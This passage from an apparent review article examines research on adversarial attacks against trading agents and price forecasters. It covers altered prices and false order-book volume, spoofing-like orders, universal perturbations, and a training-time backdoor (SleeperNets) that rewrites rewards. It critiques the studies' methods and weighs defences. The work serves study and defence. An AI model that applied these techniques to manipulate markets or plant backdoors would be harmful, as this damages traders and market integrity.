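| None | 8.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Forecast of the next price | 8.69 | 2.95 | −0.08 |
| Internal state of a recurrent network | 15.70 | 8.03 | 1.28 |
| Estimated regime probabilities | 25.65 | 15.59 | 4.52 |
| True level | 110.17 | Not tested | Not tested |

Among the agents that had to infer the regime, the one that used regime probabilities earned the most, and a larger network does not explain why. In the two simpler markets, its recurrent network had five layers of five units, while the recurrent network of the agent that used a network's internal state had twenty layers of ten units. In the hardest market, the two networks had roughly the same number of weights.

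The winning agent had another advantage because its recurrent network learned from the true regime at every step of the simulation, information that is unavailable in a real market. According to the appendix, the rival's recurrent network was trained to forecast the next price instead. Its twenty layers may also have made it harder to train. The gain therefore seems to come from teaching the network about regimes directly, and it may shrink when the developer has to estimate the regimes too.

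The averages also come from repeated test episodes, not repeated training. In Chaouki and colleagues' experiment, agents trained in the same noisy market with different random starting points scored from 0.415 to 0.671, so one training run per method can give a misleading ranking.

Even the best of these agents earned only 23 percent as much as an agent that saw the true level. No filter could close the whole gap, because the agent that saw the true level learned of each switch before the price reacted. None of the agents used the exact filter's probabilities, so the experiment does not show how much a more accurate filter would raise earnings.

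Macrì and colleagues also tested their agents on real 2025 prices for a fixed combination of Intel shares and a semiconductor fund. They trained the agents on less than a week of data and tested them on one day, 5 September. The agent with regime probabilities made a profit of 1.296 in the paper's normalised units. The agent with the internal state lost money, as did two simple rules. But the profitable agent's average profit per step was 1.07 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with a standard error of 0.93, so it could easily be luck. The results table is also inconsistent, since it gives one of the rules a negative total profit but a positive average. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

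### How selection can turn noise into apparent skill

A backtest scores a strategy on recorded data. If a researcher runs many backtests and reports the best, that strategy may have scored highest only because it happened to fit the noise in the data.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies with no skill, each on one year of data. Their measured annual Sharpe ratios will vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. If the results are independent, the best of the 100 will have an average Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which looks excellent. The best of 10 would average 1.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In the following year, the expected Sharpe ratio of each winner is 0.

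Even if one of the 100 strategies has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, it finishes first only about 8 percent of the time. The effect is weaker, but still present, when strategies are similar, because they tend to succeed and fail together.

Reinforcement learning offers many opportunities for this kind of selection, because every random starting point, network size, filter window and reward formula is another attempt. Jaisson notes that DDPG usually needs training from several starting points to work well in practice. In a simulation, the researcher can safely keep the best agent, because fresh data are always available to check it. Jaisson scored his agents on a million simulated samples. Recorded market data are limited, and the test period becomes less useful as a test each time a researcher uses it to choose between agents.

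A researcher who scores agents by profit alone can also mistake extra risk for skill. In the market with squared costs, the most profitable of Chaouki and colleagues' noisy agents made a profit of 1.674, compared with 1.298 for the optimal strategy. But no agent earned a higher reward than the optimal strategy once the penalty for risk was included. The extra profit probably came from larger positions, since holding about 30 percent more than the optimum would produce it.

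A final test on untouched data gives some protection if the researcher also reports how many versions came before it. Nagy and colleagues' second experiment shows the value of testing on a new period. Their agent still succeeded at low and medium noise in 2022, but it no longer broke even at high noise. Macrì and colleagues' test is less reassuring because they describe fitting the weights of the two assets before setting the test day aside. If the fit included that day, the test was not fully independent.

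### Why coping with random noise is not enough against an attacker

None of these experiments included an attacker. Like a belief state, the running average with weights of 90 and 10 percent relies on errors being independent. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every observation, the errors don't cancel out. The average moves by 90 percent of the false shift within 22 steps and eventually by all of it, as it would after a real change in the market.

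An attacker can also coordinate errors across inputs. Suppose an agent reads 192 market numbers, as Huang's does, but only adds or subtracts each one and buys if the total is above zero. Random errors of plus or minus 0.01 in each number would typically move the total by about 0.14. An attacker who knows which numbers the agent adds and which it subtracts can choose the sign of each error so that errors of the same size all push the total in one direction, moving it by 1.92.

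Each error is the same size in random noise as in an attack, but the attack is almost 14 times as strong. Random errors would all line up in the attacker's chosen direction only once in 2¹⁹² draws, so an agent trained on random noise will almost certainly never have seen the errors an attacker would choose.

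## Experiments that alter the recorded data read by reinforcement-learning agents

Two early replay experiments measured how much deliberate errors in market data harm trading agents. In 2020, Faghan and colleagues altered the prices and indicators that two agents read. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy*, added false volume to the order book that a third agent read.

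### Two agents and one altered entry

Faghan and colleagues use two deep Q-networks, which are Q-learning agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network. The simpler agent trades one share at a time, using Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. For each of the last ten minutes, it receives a "bar" of three numbers: the highest, lowest and closing price, each relative to the opening price. It also receives whether it has bought a share and how much its position has gained or lost. It can buy, wait or sell, and it pays a commission.

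The other agent runs on TensorTrade, an open-source framework that some people also use for live trading. It trades bitcoin on hourly data from early 2020 and starts with 10,000 dollars and 10 bitcoins. For each of the last 20 hours, it sees the logarithmic change in price and two common indicators, MACD and the relative strength index (RSI). MACD compares a fast moving average of the price with a slow one. RSI runs from 0 to 100 and is high when recent moves were mostly upward. The agent has 181 actions: waiting, plus 180 combinations of buying or selling, trade size, and the profit or loss at which to close the trade.

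The attacker altered only the newest of the ten bars in the agent's history. If the change altered the agent's action, the false bar stayed in the history, so several of the ten could eventually be false. Otherwise, the researchers discarded the change. They attacked every step in some runs and a random share of the steps in others.

All of these attacks were white-box, so the attacker could try out each change before sending it.

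### The attacks

The delay attack needs no calculation. The agent receives the newest entry one step late, so the simple agent decides using information that is a minute old. The numbers are all genuine, but a timestamp check might expose the delay if the attacker had not altered the timestamps too.

In the FGSM attack on the simple agent, the first shift was 0.0001. If the agent's action stayed the same, the attacker tried larger shifts, up to 0.001 on the fifth attempt. For a share that opens at 100.00, these shifts are between 1 and 10 cents.

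The Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest change that works. In its general form, the attacker minimises

(size of the change)² + c × (how far the original action is still ahead of the others)

where the constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The attacker adjusts the change repeatedly, following the gradient of this total. This takes much more computation than FGSM but usually finds smaller changes.

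Faghan and colleagues used both methods for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the agent changes its action at all, and for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the agent takes the action the attacker wants. For the simple agent, the targeted action was the one with the lowest Q-value.

### How plausible the false data were

After calculating each attack on the simple agent, the researchers corrected any altered bar that was invalid because its high was below the opening price, its low was above the opening price, or its close was outside the range between the low and the high. These corrections caused some attacks to fail.

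The alterations could be very small. On a share that opened at 100.00, one successful FGSM change lowered the high and the close from 100.29 to 100.27 and raised the low from 99.95 to 99.98. Someone looking at a chart would be unlikely to notice the change, but comparing the data with a second price feed would reveal it. The rules also did not require altered prices to be multiples of the exchange's smallest price step.

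The Carlini-Wagner examples are much less subtle, although the method is supposed to find small changes. In one, the attack changed a bar's close from 100.71 to 100.02, which erased almost the whole move and was about seven times the largest FGSM shift. All five printed examples of the untargeted attack flatten the bar in this way. A likely reason is that the researchers limited the search to 100 rounds with large steps to save computation.

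The false data for the TensorTrade agent were often implausible. In one FGSM example, the attack changed an hourly fall of 0.02 percent to one of 3 percent, or from about 1.40 dollars to about 238 dollars with bitcoin at 8,000 dollars. Yet the RSI barely moved, from 58.7 to 58.4. If the price had been moving by an average of 0.4 percent an hour, a real fall of 3 percent would have lowered the RSI to about 43. No sequence of prices would have produced these three numbers together, so recalculating the indicators from the prices would have exposed the attack. Three of the printed targeted examples contain an RSI above 100, which is impossible.

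### How often the agents changed their actions

On the simple agent, the success rate depended on both the method and how often the attacker struck. These percentages follow from Faghan and colleagues' counts of attempts and failures:

| Attack on the simple agent | 1% of steps attacked | 10% | 50% | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, any other action | 98% | 95% | 79% | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, any other action | 50% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
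| FGSM, lowest-valued action | 98% | 94% | 71% | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, lowest-valued action | 10% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The last column covers 31,779 attempts in each row. The Carlini-Wagner search ran with rough settings, so FGSM's advantage doesn't show that it is the better method.

FGSM succeeded less often when the attacks were more frequent. With frequent attacks, the agent's history still contained earlier false bars and the agent had already made different trades, so it was probably deciding in situations where it favored its preferred action over the alternatives by a wider margin. The success rate of occasional attacks is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of continuous attacks.

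The published counts of changed actions include many that can't have affected the portfolio. The simple agent can hold only one share, so buying when it already has one has the same effect as waiting, as does selling when it has none. At any moment, two of its three actions are therefore equivalent, and an attack that switches between them leaves the portfolio unchanged.

The TensorTrade agent was harder to manipulate. When the attacker tried to alter the data at every opportunity, FGSM changed the type of action (buy, sell or wait) in only 6 of 242 attempts. At seven further steps, the attacker did nothing because earlier false data had already changed the action. Carlini-Wagner succeeded in 6 of 246 attempts, and earlier false data had already changed the action at three further steps.

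These rates are low partly because the definition of success was stricter. An attack that changed only the size of a purchase, or the loss at which the agent would sell, counted as a failure, although such changes can still cost money.

The targeted attacks on this agent never produced the exact action the attacker wanted, in 248 attempts with FGSM or 249 with Carlini-Wagner. Faghan and colleagues count most of these attempts as partial successes because the agent's action was at least of the desired type. By that definition, an attempt can count even if the agent was going to take an action of that type anyway. (The table of results lists the 248 FGSM attempts under a 10 percent attack rate and 28 attempts under 100 percent, so it has probably swapped those rows.)

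### What the reported losses mean

Faghan and colleagues present the losses as graphs of total reward, without a table of final values. For the simple agent, the reward is the percentage profit on each trade minus commission. The graph of the delay attack extends down to −20, while the graphs of the two untargeted perturbation attacks, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, stop at 0, so at least one delayed run reached a lower point than any run under those two attacks. A delay of one minute may be the more serious threat to this agent, since it requires no knowledge of the network.

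The number of changed actions is also a poor predictor of the loss, because a few badly timed trades can lose more than many harmless changes. The targeted FGSM attack forced the lowest-valued action at half of all steps, and its graph stops at 0. The Carlini-Wagner attack did so at only 3 percent of steps when it ran continuously, but its graph extends to −20.

The TensorTrade agent's reward is hard to interpret. It totals about 140 million over roughly 250 steps, an average of more than half a million per step. The reward is meant to be a Sharpe ratio, and no real Sharpe ratio comes near that. The likely cause is the formula, which adds a small number to the volatility to avoid dividing by zero. If that number were a billionth, a gain of 0.1 percent with no measured volatility would score a million, and a handful of such steps would largely determine the total.

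The graphs of net worth, presumably in dollars, give a different picture. The figures here are approximate and come from the scales of the graphs:

| Attack on the TensorTrade agent | Largest fall in total reward | Change in net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 3 million | Down to −250 |
| Untargeted Carlini-Wagner | 140 million | Between −20 and +60 |
| Targeted FGSM | 20 million | Down to −2,000 |
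| Targeted Carlini-Wagner | 140 million | Between −1,400 and +200 |

The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the agent's reward by more than 40 times as much as untargeted FGSM did. It caused almost no financial loss, however, and at times the attacked agent had more money than the undisturbed one. This was possible because the agent was not trading optimally, so an action forced by the attack could turn out better than the agent's own choice.

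With bitcoin at 8,000 dollars, the starting portfolio was worth 90,000 dollars, so the worst loss in the table is about 2 percent over ten days. The worst loss from an untargeted attack is about 0.3 percent. Most of the portfolio was bitcoin, whose price the attack could not affect. Faghan and colleagues point out that total reward does not necessarily reflect the effect on net worth, and they warn that a firm watching only the reward might not notice how much money it is losing. For the same reason, a collapse in reward is not evidence of a financial loss.

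The experiment is also small, with only one agent of each kind and no repeated runs or error bars reported. Chaouki and colleagues' agents, which differed only in their random starting points, earned very different rewards, so retraining either agent here might have made it much easier or harder to attack. The partial attacks also hit randomly chosen steps, so another random selection would have affected different trades. The researchers did not describe a separate test period or compare the attacks with random errors of the same size. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the attacker's choices rather than the agent's sensitivity to any error.

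The study establishes that a white-box attacker can often change the simple agent's action by altering prices by a few hundredths of a percent, but its evidence on financial losses is much weaker.

### An attacker that learns to add false volume

Chen and colleagues attacked a portfolio agent trained on Taiwanese market data. The agent's inputs include the volumes at the five best bids and five best asks. The attacker is a second reinforcement-learning agent that adds false volume to those levels and receives a higher reward when the first agent's portfolio does worse.

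Training an attacker puts into practice Zhang and colleagues' point that reinforcement learning can find an attack on a fixed policy. Unlike FGSM, a trained attacker can learn when to attack as well as what to change.

A cap limited how much volume the attacker could add. If the bids and asks in the five levels have equal total volume, the imbalance is 0. Adding 10 percent to the bids raises it to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and adding 50 percent raises it to 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. Under a tight cap, the attacker can therefore change the agent's action only when the agent was already close to choosing a different one.

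Like a real spoofer, the attacker can only add volume, whereas the one in Faghan and colleagues' experiment rewrites prices.

Chen and colleagues used rolling tests, training on one stretch of history, testing on the period that followed, and then moving both forward in time. This makes a good result less likely to depend on one unusual period.

### How trading costs can do most of the damage

False volume data can hurt a portfolio agent by leading it to hold the wrong assets or to trade more often. Suppose an attack reduces a portfolio's value from 1 to 0.92 when trading is free, but to 0.04 when each trade costs 0.25 percent. The agent's choice of assets then loses 8 percent of the money, and trading costs take about 96 percent of the rest.

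A small cost can do this because it compounds. If c is the cost per unit traded and τ is the value traded at each step as a share of the portfolio (the turnover), then costs alone reduce the portfolio after n steps to:

final value = starting value × (1 − cτ)ⁿ

Suppose the agent sells half of its portfolio at every step and buys other assets with the proceeds. The two trades together equal the portfolio's full value, so τ is 1 and the agent pays 0.25 percent each time. The portfolio halves when 0.9975ⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = log(0.5)/log(0.9975), or about 277 steps.

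| What the agent does at each step | Turnover | Cost per step | Steps until the portfolio halves | Value left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a tenth of the portfolio | 0.2 | 0.05% | 1,386 | 61% |
| Replaces half | 1 | 0.25% | 277 | 8% |
| Replaces everything | 2 | 0.50% | 138 | 0.7% |

If the attack causes the same trades with and without trading costs, the drop from 0.92 to 0.04 requires about 1,250 payments of 0.25 percent. Most of the harm in this example comes from making the agent repeatedly reverse its decisions, like the agent that bought and sold five times in ten steps.

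That also suggests a firm could reduce this kind of loss by limiting an agent's turnover, or by training it with realistic trading costs so that it does not trade on small changes in the order book. Either measure would work even if the agent still treated the false volume as real.

Some of the cost may not come from the attack. An agent that replaces half of its portfolio at every step would lose 92 percent in 1,000 steps even without an attack. The fair measure of the attack's effect is the gap between the attacked and undisturbed agents when both pay the same costs.

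A comparison between a trained attacker and FGSM is likewise meaningful only when each victim pays the same amount per trade. In the example, a single attack leaves either 0.92 or 0.04 of the portfolio, depending only on the cost. If one attack is tested with costs and another without, the costs could account for the entire difference between them.

The money lost to trading costs doesn't go to the attacker, either. It goes to brokers, the exchange and the tax authorities.

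### What the recorded order book leaves out

Chen and colleagues' experiment relies on three assumptions about the market, and they affect the result in different ways.

Recorded prices do not react to the false volume. In a real market, other traders might see the extra bids and buy, which would raise the price before the victim acts. The higher price could increase the victim's loss or, if the victim already owned the asset, give it a profit.

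These experiments assume that the market always has enough liquidity for the attacked agent to trade at the recorded prices. For a large portfolio, this assumption understates the damage, because an agent that constantly replaces its holdings would also push prices against itself.

The experiment assumes that nobody ever fills the false orders, so the attack is free and looks easier than it is. If the attacker placed one false order at each of 1,250 steps and other traders filled 1 percent of them, the attacker would have 12 or 13 unwanted trades. An attack on ten price levels in several assets would produce many more.

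The assumption that added orders won't be filled is least realistic under continuous trading. In a market that matches orders only at set times, a trader can add an order and cancel it before the next match. When trading is continuous, someone can fill the order as soon as it arrives, and an order at the best price is especially likely to be filled.

The experiment makes more sense as a model of an altered data feed. The false volume then exists only in the data the victim receives, so other traders cannot react to it or fill it. But the attacker would have to break into the connection, and could then change prices as well as volumes.

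### Whether later work has repeated these studies

Neither experiment seems to have a published replication. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, still uses the 2020 study as an example of an attack on trading agents. It discusses the study under transfer attacks, in which an attacker calculates the change on a copy and uses it against a different model. In the experiments, however, the attacker used the victim's own network.

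Faghan and colleagues argue that an outsider could get around this by building a copy of the agent that imitates its decisions. In an undated abstract, they add such an imitation attack to the same work but give no results, so how well their attacks would work from a copy is still unknown.

Zeng and colleagues name private data as one obstacle to reproducing financial studies. This applies less to the TensorTrade experiment, since its data come with the framework. Another group could repeat the experiment with 20 agents instead of one, measure net worth, and add a comparison with random errors.

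Researchers have instead moved on to other designs, including attacks on price-prediction models that read the order book. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) notes that earlier gradient-based attacks edited the victim's inputs directly and used historical data, and it uses a simulated exchange. *TraderBench* (2026) still alters recorded cryptocurrency prices, but it does so to test agents built on language models.

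### Tampering during training

In the closest later experiment on a reinforcement-learning trader, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024, *SleeperNets*) altered the data at an earlier stage, planting a backdoor in a bitcoin-trading agent during training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the agent take a chosen action whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its observation.

Their attacker has broken into the computer that trains the agent. After each training episode, the attacker selects a few steps at random, inserts the trigger into the recorded observations and rewrites the rewards. In the idealised version, the new reward at a triggered step is:

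(1 for the chosen action, 0 for any other) − γ × value of the next state

The subtraction cancels the agent's expected later earnings, so the attacker's chosen action is worth exactly 1 and every other action is worth 0, however bad a trade the chosen action is. The attacker also corrects the previous step's reward so that the false entries do not change what the agent learns about ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the chosen action when the trigger is present and still trades as well as possible when it is absent. In practice, the attacker has to estimate the expected earnings from the completed episode.

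When the trigger was present, the trading agent took the attacker's chosen action 100 percent of the time, on average over three training runs. Two older backdoor methods, which use fixed rewards, achieved 97.5 and 38.8 percent. Without the trigger, the agent earned on average at least as much as one trained on clean data, although the results varied by 18.5 percentage points. The attacker needed to alter as few as 0.0006 percent of observations, or six in a million.

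This kind of attack is harder to notice than a false price feed because the agent passes an ordinary backtest. But the success rate measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen action, and the experiment does not show how much money an attacker could take from the agent. The attacker also needs access to the training computer and, later, to something that puts the trigger into the agent's observations. Rathbun and colleagues did not study which trigger patterns work best, so it is unclear whether a trader could produce a trigger with real orders.

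The altered rewards can also become very large, so the developer may find them by scanning the training records for outliers. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training system as well.

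## Experiments that alter the order book read by price-prediction models

Many trading systems use a model to forecast the price and a separate rule to turn the forecast into orders. The rule may be as simple as "buy when the forecast is up", or it may be a reinforcement-learning policy, like the agent that Nagy and colleagues trained to trade on a noisy forecast. An attacker who can falsify the forecast can therefore influence the trades without changing the rule.

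Two papers first released in 2020 tested how easily an attacker could mislead price-prediction models by altering the order book. Neither tested attacks on trading agents, and nobody traded on the false forecasts, so the results count wrong predictions rather than lost money.

### Forecasts from a summary of the order book

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, used Nasdaq order-book records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second. They reduced each snapshot to the average of the ten best bid prices and ten best ask prices, weighted by the number of shares waiting at each. A model received 60 seconds of these averages, or 6,000 numbers, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds.

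This average multiplies each price by the size on its own side of the book, unlike the size-weighted price that Duflot and Robineau gave their agent. In the book with 500 shares bid at 100.00 and 300 offered at 100.02, a false order to sell 600 more at 100.02 lowers the size-weighted price from 100.0125 to about 100.007, but raises Goldblum and colleagues' average from 100.0075 to about 100.013. An attacker who assumes the wrong formula may therefore push the victim's forecast in the wrong direction.

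For each stock, the researchers trained a linear classifier, a multi-layer perceptron (a standard neural network, here with four wide layers) and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). These simple models were meant as a test bed, not as competitors to trading firms' systems. They predicted correctly 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing among the three outcomes.

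### How a false order stays in the book

The attacker could add orders at any of the ten best prices on either side, but only in whole numbers of shares. It could not change prices or remove anyone else's orders. Its orders could not total more than $100,000.

A real order stays in the book until someone fills it or its owner cancels it, so adding shares to a single snapshot would be unrealistic. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a simplified simulation that adds the attacker's shares to every later snapshot with orders at the same price. At the first recorded trade at that price, the simulation treats the whole false order as filled and removes it.

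Suppose the best ask is 9.01 and the attacker offers 600 shares at 9.02, the second-best level. If another trader then offers shares at 9.00, the false order drops to the third level but still counts. If someone later buys 100 shares at 9.02, all 600 false shares disappear. On a real exchange, those 100 shares would come from whoever was first in the queue, and most of the false order would probably remain.

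The simulation replays recorded market data, so no other trader reacts to the false orders. But it lets the attacker calculate how each added order will affect the forecast and adjust the orders until the model makes a wrong prediction or the attacker's budget runs out.

### Calculated orders against random ones

For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues added random orders worth more than two million dollars. The capital figures in the table are the average value of the orders in a calculated attack.

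| Stock | Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, random orders | Correct, calculated orders | Capital for calculated orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | Perceptron | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Perceptron | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
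| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Perceptron | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

On Ford, the attack overturned 80 percent of the perceptron's correct forecasts with orders that made up 0.4 percent of the shares in the book. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about 180 dollars, compared with 9 dollars for Ford, and its trading volume was lower. A budget of 100,000 dollars buys about 11,100 Ford shares but 555 Nvidia shares. Whole Nvidia shares were therefore too coarse a unit for the fine adjustments the attacker had calculated.

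Random orders left three of the nine models with 33.0 to 33.7 percent accuracy, about as good as guessing. The models were little better than guessing to begin with, so Goldblum and colleagues are too generous in concluding that they withstand random orders. The comparison still shows that calculating the orders matters, because calculated orders did far more damage with a small fraction of the money.

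The attacker in this test also had information that no trader has. It knew the correct forecast, so it could attack only when the model was going to be right. It saw the whole minute before choosing the orders for its first second, and it had full access to the model. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test a way to find weaknesses rather than a simulation of a realistic threat.

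### One set of orders for many situations

To remove these advantages, Goldblum and colleagues calculated a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs. The perturbation is a fixed schedule of orders, each defined by its time within the minute and its distance from the best price. The attacker uses past data to prepare a schedule aimed at one particular forecast, then uses it without knowing what the market will do.

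The researchers also tested whether a change calculated on one model misleads another, which is called transfer. The percentages below are for Ford. They include only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the one the attacker wanted.

| Model used to calculate the orders | Linear model misled | Perceptron misled | LSTM misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
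| Perceptron | 11.9% | 36.1% | 40.5% |

The false orders made up about 1 percent of the shares in the book. The LSTM lost the fewest correct forecasts under direct attack but was the easiest to mislead with orders calculated using another model. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which an attacker learns little from a model's gradients even though the model is fragile. A developer who tests only with direct gradient attacks could therefore mistake a fragile forecaster for a robust one.

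These rates are less alarming than they look. They cover only the forecasts the models got right, which were about 36 percent of the total. The schedules were also not compared with random ones of the same size.

Many of the calculated orders lay at the outer edges of the book, which Goldblum and colleagues compare to human spoofing. The attack may simply have exploited the averaging formula, since an order moves the average more when its price is further from it. In a book of 10,000 shares with an average price of 9.00, adding 100 shares at 9.10 moves the average ten times as far as adding them at 9.01.

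The forecasts were scored against the recorded outcome, so a forecast that was right about the altered book could count as an error. If false sell orders raise the average at the end of the minute and the attacker then cancels them, the average will fall back. A forecast of "down" would then be correct for the altered book, but it would be scored as wrong if the recorded average stayed level or rose.

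### One fixed change to a price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues altered prices instead of the order book. Their three prediction models were a standard deep network, a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns) and a recurrent network. Each model read 25 one-minute records of the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the volume traded, then predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The models were right 66 to 68 percent of the time on test data.

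An attacker can't know future prices, and current prices would move before it could calculate a change for them. Nehemya and colleagues therefore looked for one fixed pattern of small shifts that would produce an "up" forecast on as many past examples as possible. They calculated it from three days of data in early January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks.

The pattern changed closing prices by an average of about 0.02 percent, or 3.6 cents on a share costing 141 dollars. A share that typically moves 1 percent in a day moves about 0.05 percent in a minute, so the false shifts are smaller than ordinary fluctuations. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) had also measured changes relative to the share price, because one dollar is a much larger fraction of a low price.

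When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim model, the attack made it predict "up" more than 92 percent of the time on average for Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple. Half of the test samples were rises and half were falls, so a model that predicts "up" 92 percent of the time can be right on at most 58 percent of them. In a larger test on 15 stocks, the rate of "up" forecasts was between 90 and 94 percent in each of three price groups.

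Random shifts of the same size, 0.02 percent, changed 16 to 18 percent of the forecasts on those 15 stocks. The paper defines this measure as the share of samples misclassified, but the models misclassify about a third of unaltered samples, so it must count changed forecasts. Nehemya and colleagues stress that random shifts hardly affected how often the models predicted "up". But the models are fragile even without an attacker, because such small random shifts change so many individual forecasts.

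The pattern worked best in the first week and gradually became less effective. It was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply. The attacker had prepared the pattern in a calm market, and a shift of a few cents could not always hide a steep fall.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Nehemya and colleagues tested the attack without knowledge of the target model by calculating the pattern on one model and using it on the other two. For IBM and Apple stock, the pattern produced "up" forecasts 93 to 95 percent of the time, about as often as when the attacker knew the model.

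Here too, about half of the forecasts would have been "up" anyway, so the attack reversed roughly 85 to 90 percent of the rest. That is still far more than the 24 to 40 percent that Goldblum and colleagues' orders achieved when they were transferred to a different type of neural network. The rates are not directly comparable, because Goldblum and colleagues counted only correct forecasts and could add only whole shares to a real book.

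Nehemya and colleagues' three models all used the same training data and the same code for turning prices into inputs. The researchers think the shared code made the models vulnerable to the same pattern, which is a less worrying explanation for the high transfer rate. An outsider would not usually have that code, so the result is more relevant to traders who download the same open-source program than to a firm that builds its own.

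Timing could be a bigger obstacle. The test treated each 25-minute window as a separate sample, but a live forecaster's windows overlap. The price at 10:25 is the last in one window and the second to last in the next, where the fixed pattern requires a different shift. Unless the victim downloads all 25 records again for every forecast, the attacker would have to change prices the victim has already stored, or the full pattern would line up only once every 25 minutes.

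### Defences against the fixed pattern

Nehemya and colleagues tried two defences. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knew the exact pattern and that the attacker would not respond.

One defence was a detector trained to recognise altered data. A simple method that compares each sample with its nearest neighbours failed to find the altered samples. A neural network found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both methods got worse over the weeks, so a firm would have to keep retraining them. Running a detector also takes time, which some fast traders would not accept.

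For the other defence, adversarial training, the researchers added altered samples labelled with the correct answers to the training data. When these made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the share of "up" forecasts under attack fell from over 90 percent to about 70 percent, but accuracy on clean data also dropped, from almost 70 percent to a little under 60 percent. Relative to a 50 percent baseline, the attack's effect and the model's accuracy advantage both shrank by about half.

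Nehemya and colleagues conclude from this that adversarial training is unsuitable for trading. Their test is too narrow to support that conclusion, since it covers only one kind of attack and one way of retraining. It does show that a developer has to measure how much a defence worsens ordinary forecasting.

The researchers also suggest buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that disagree, although they did not test the idea. It is probably the best protection against an altered feed because the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance. However, extra feeds cost money, and brokers' prices differ slightly even without tampering, so a fast trader would have to distinguish those differences from an attacker's shift of 0.02 percent.

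### An account or a data feed

Like any spoofer, the attacker described by Goldblum and colleagues needs a trading account, fast software and enough capital to back its orders. Placing these orders with the intention of cancelling them would be illegal in the United States under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Comparing data feeds would not help the victim, because all accurate feeds would show the same false orders.

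In Nehemya and colleagues' attack, the attacker must control the data the victim receives. The attacker could be an intruder on the connection between broker and client, a dishonest broker, or a hacker who has broken into an honest one. The attacker risks no trading capital, and by working through a broker could mislead many clients at once. But the attack doesn't change the market itself, so the victim's orders still fill at the true price. A careful firm could notice that it keeps trading at prices different from those quoted, although it might dismiss a three-cent gap as slippage.

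Nehemya and colleagues argue that the order-book attack works only on stocks with little trading, because a busy book changes before the attacker's orders arrive. Yet Goldblum and colleagues had the most success on low-priced, heavily traded shares. If both are right, the stocks that are easiest to attack on recorded data are among the hardest to attack in practice. The simulation can't test this because it has no delay between choosing an order and placing it.

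### Forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Both studies used small models and data at least seven years old. No later work seems to have repeated either attack on a current forecaster and measured the trading losses, but several recent studies test parts of the problem.

In an undergraduate research project, *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked a neural network that predicts S&P 500 share prices 20 days ahead from the previous 100 days. The attack had full access to the model and could change each daily price by up to 2 percent. It doubled the upward slope of the forecast but raised the average error only from 2.15 to 2.26 dollars. FGSM, an attack designed only to make the forecast wrong, raised the error to 2.57 dollars but hardly changed the slope.

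A firm that monitors only average error could therefore miss an attack that makes a flat share look attractive. A detector trained on the altered prices was right 52 to 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. But a 2 percent change is about a hundred times as large as Nehemya and colleagues' shifts, and anyone who checked the published closing price would see it.

Large pretrained forecasters have similar weaknesses. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small calculated changes to their inputs could badly degrade their forecasts or steer them towards chosen values. The study covers several fields besides finance and leaves defences to future work. *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) had already added minimum-size orders to order books to compare ways of presenting the book to a model.

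In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) give the best picture of how a current model responds to added orders, although they were not trying to fool it. Their model, a Transformer, reads the last 512 order-book messages, including cancellations, and predicts the mid price over the next 100. They trained and tested it on seven Nasdaq stocks from October 2025 to February 2026.

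The researchers added artificial messages to the end of real sequences and measured how much this changed a score, defined as the predicted probability of a rise minus that of a fall. An added market order typically moved this score by 0.10 to 0.13. An order that was placed and then deleted had a much weaker effect, and almost none if it was at the second-best price.

A model that sees cancellations may still be vulnerable to spoofing, because a spoofer profits while the false order is still in the book. Linna and colleagues measured the forecast after the order was deleted, so their result for deleted orders does not cover that period. Orders that stayed in the book shifted the forecast, and larger ones generally shifted it more.

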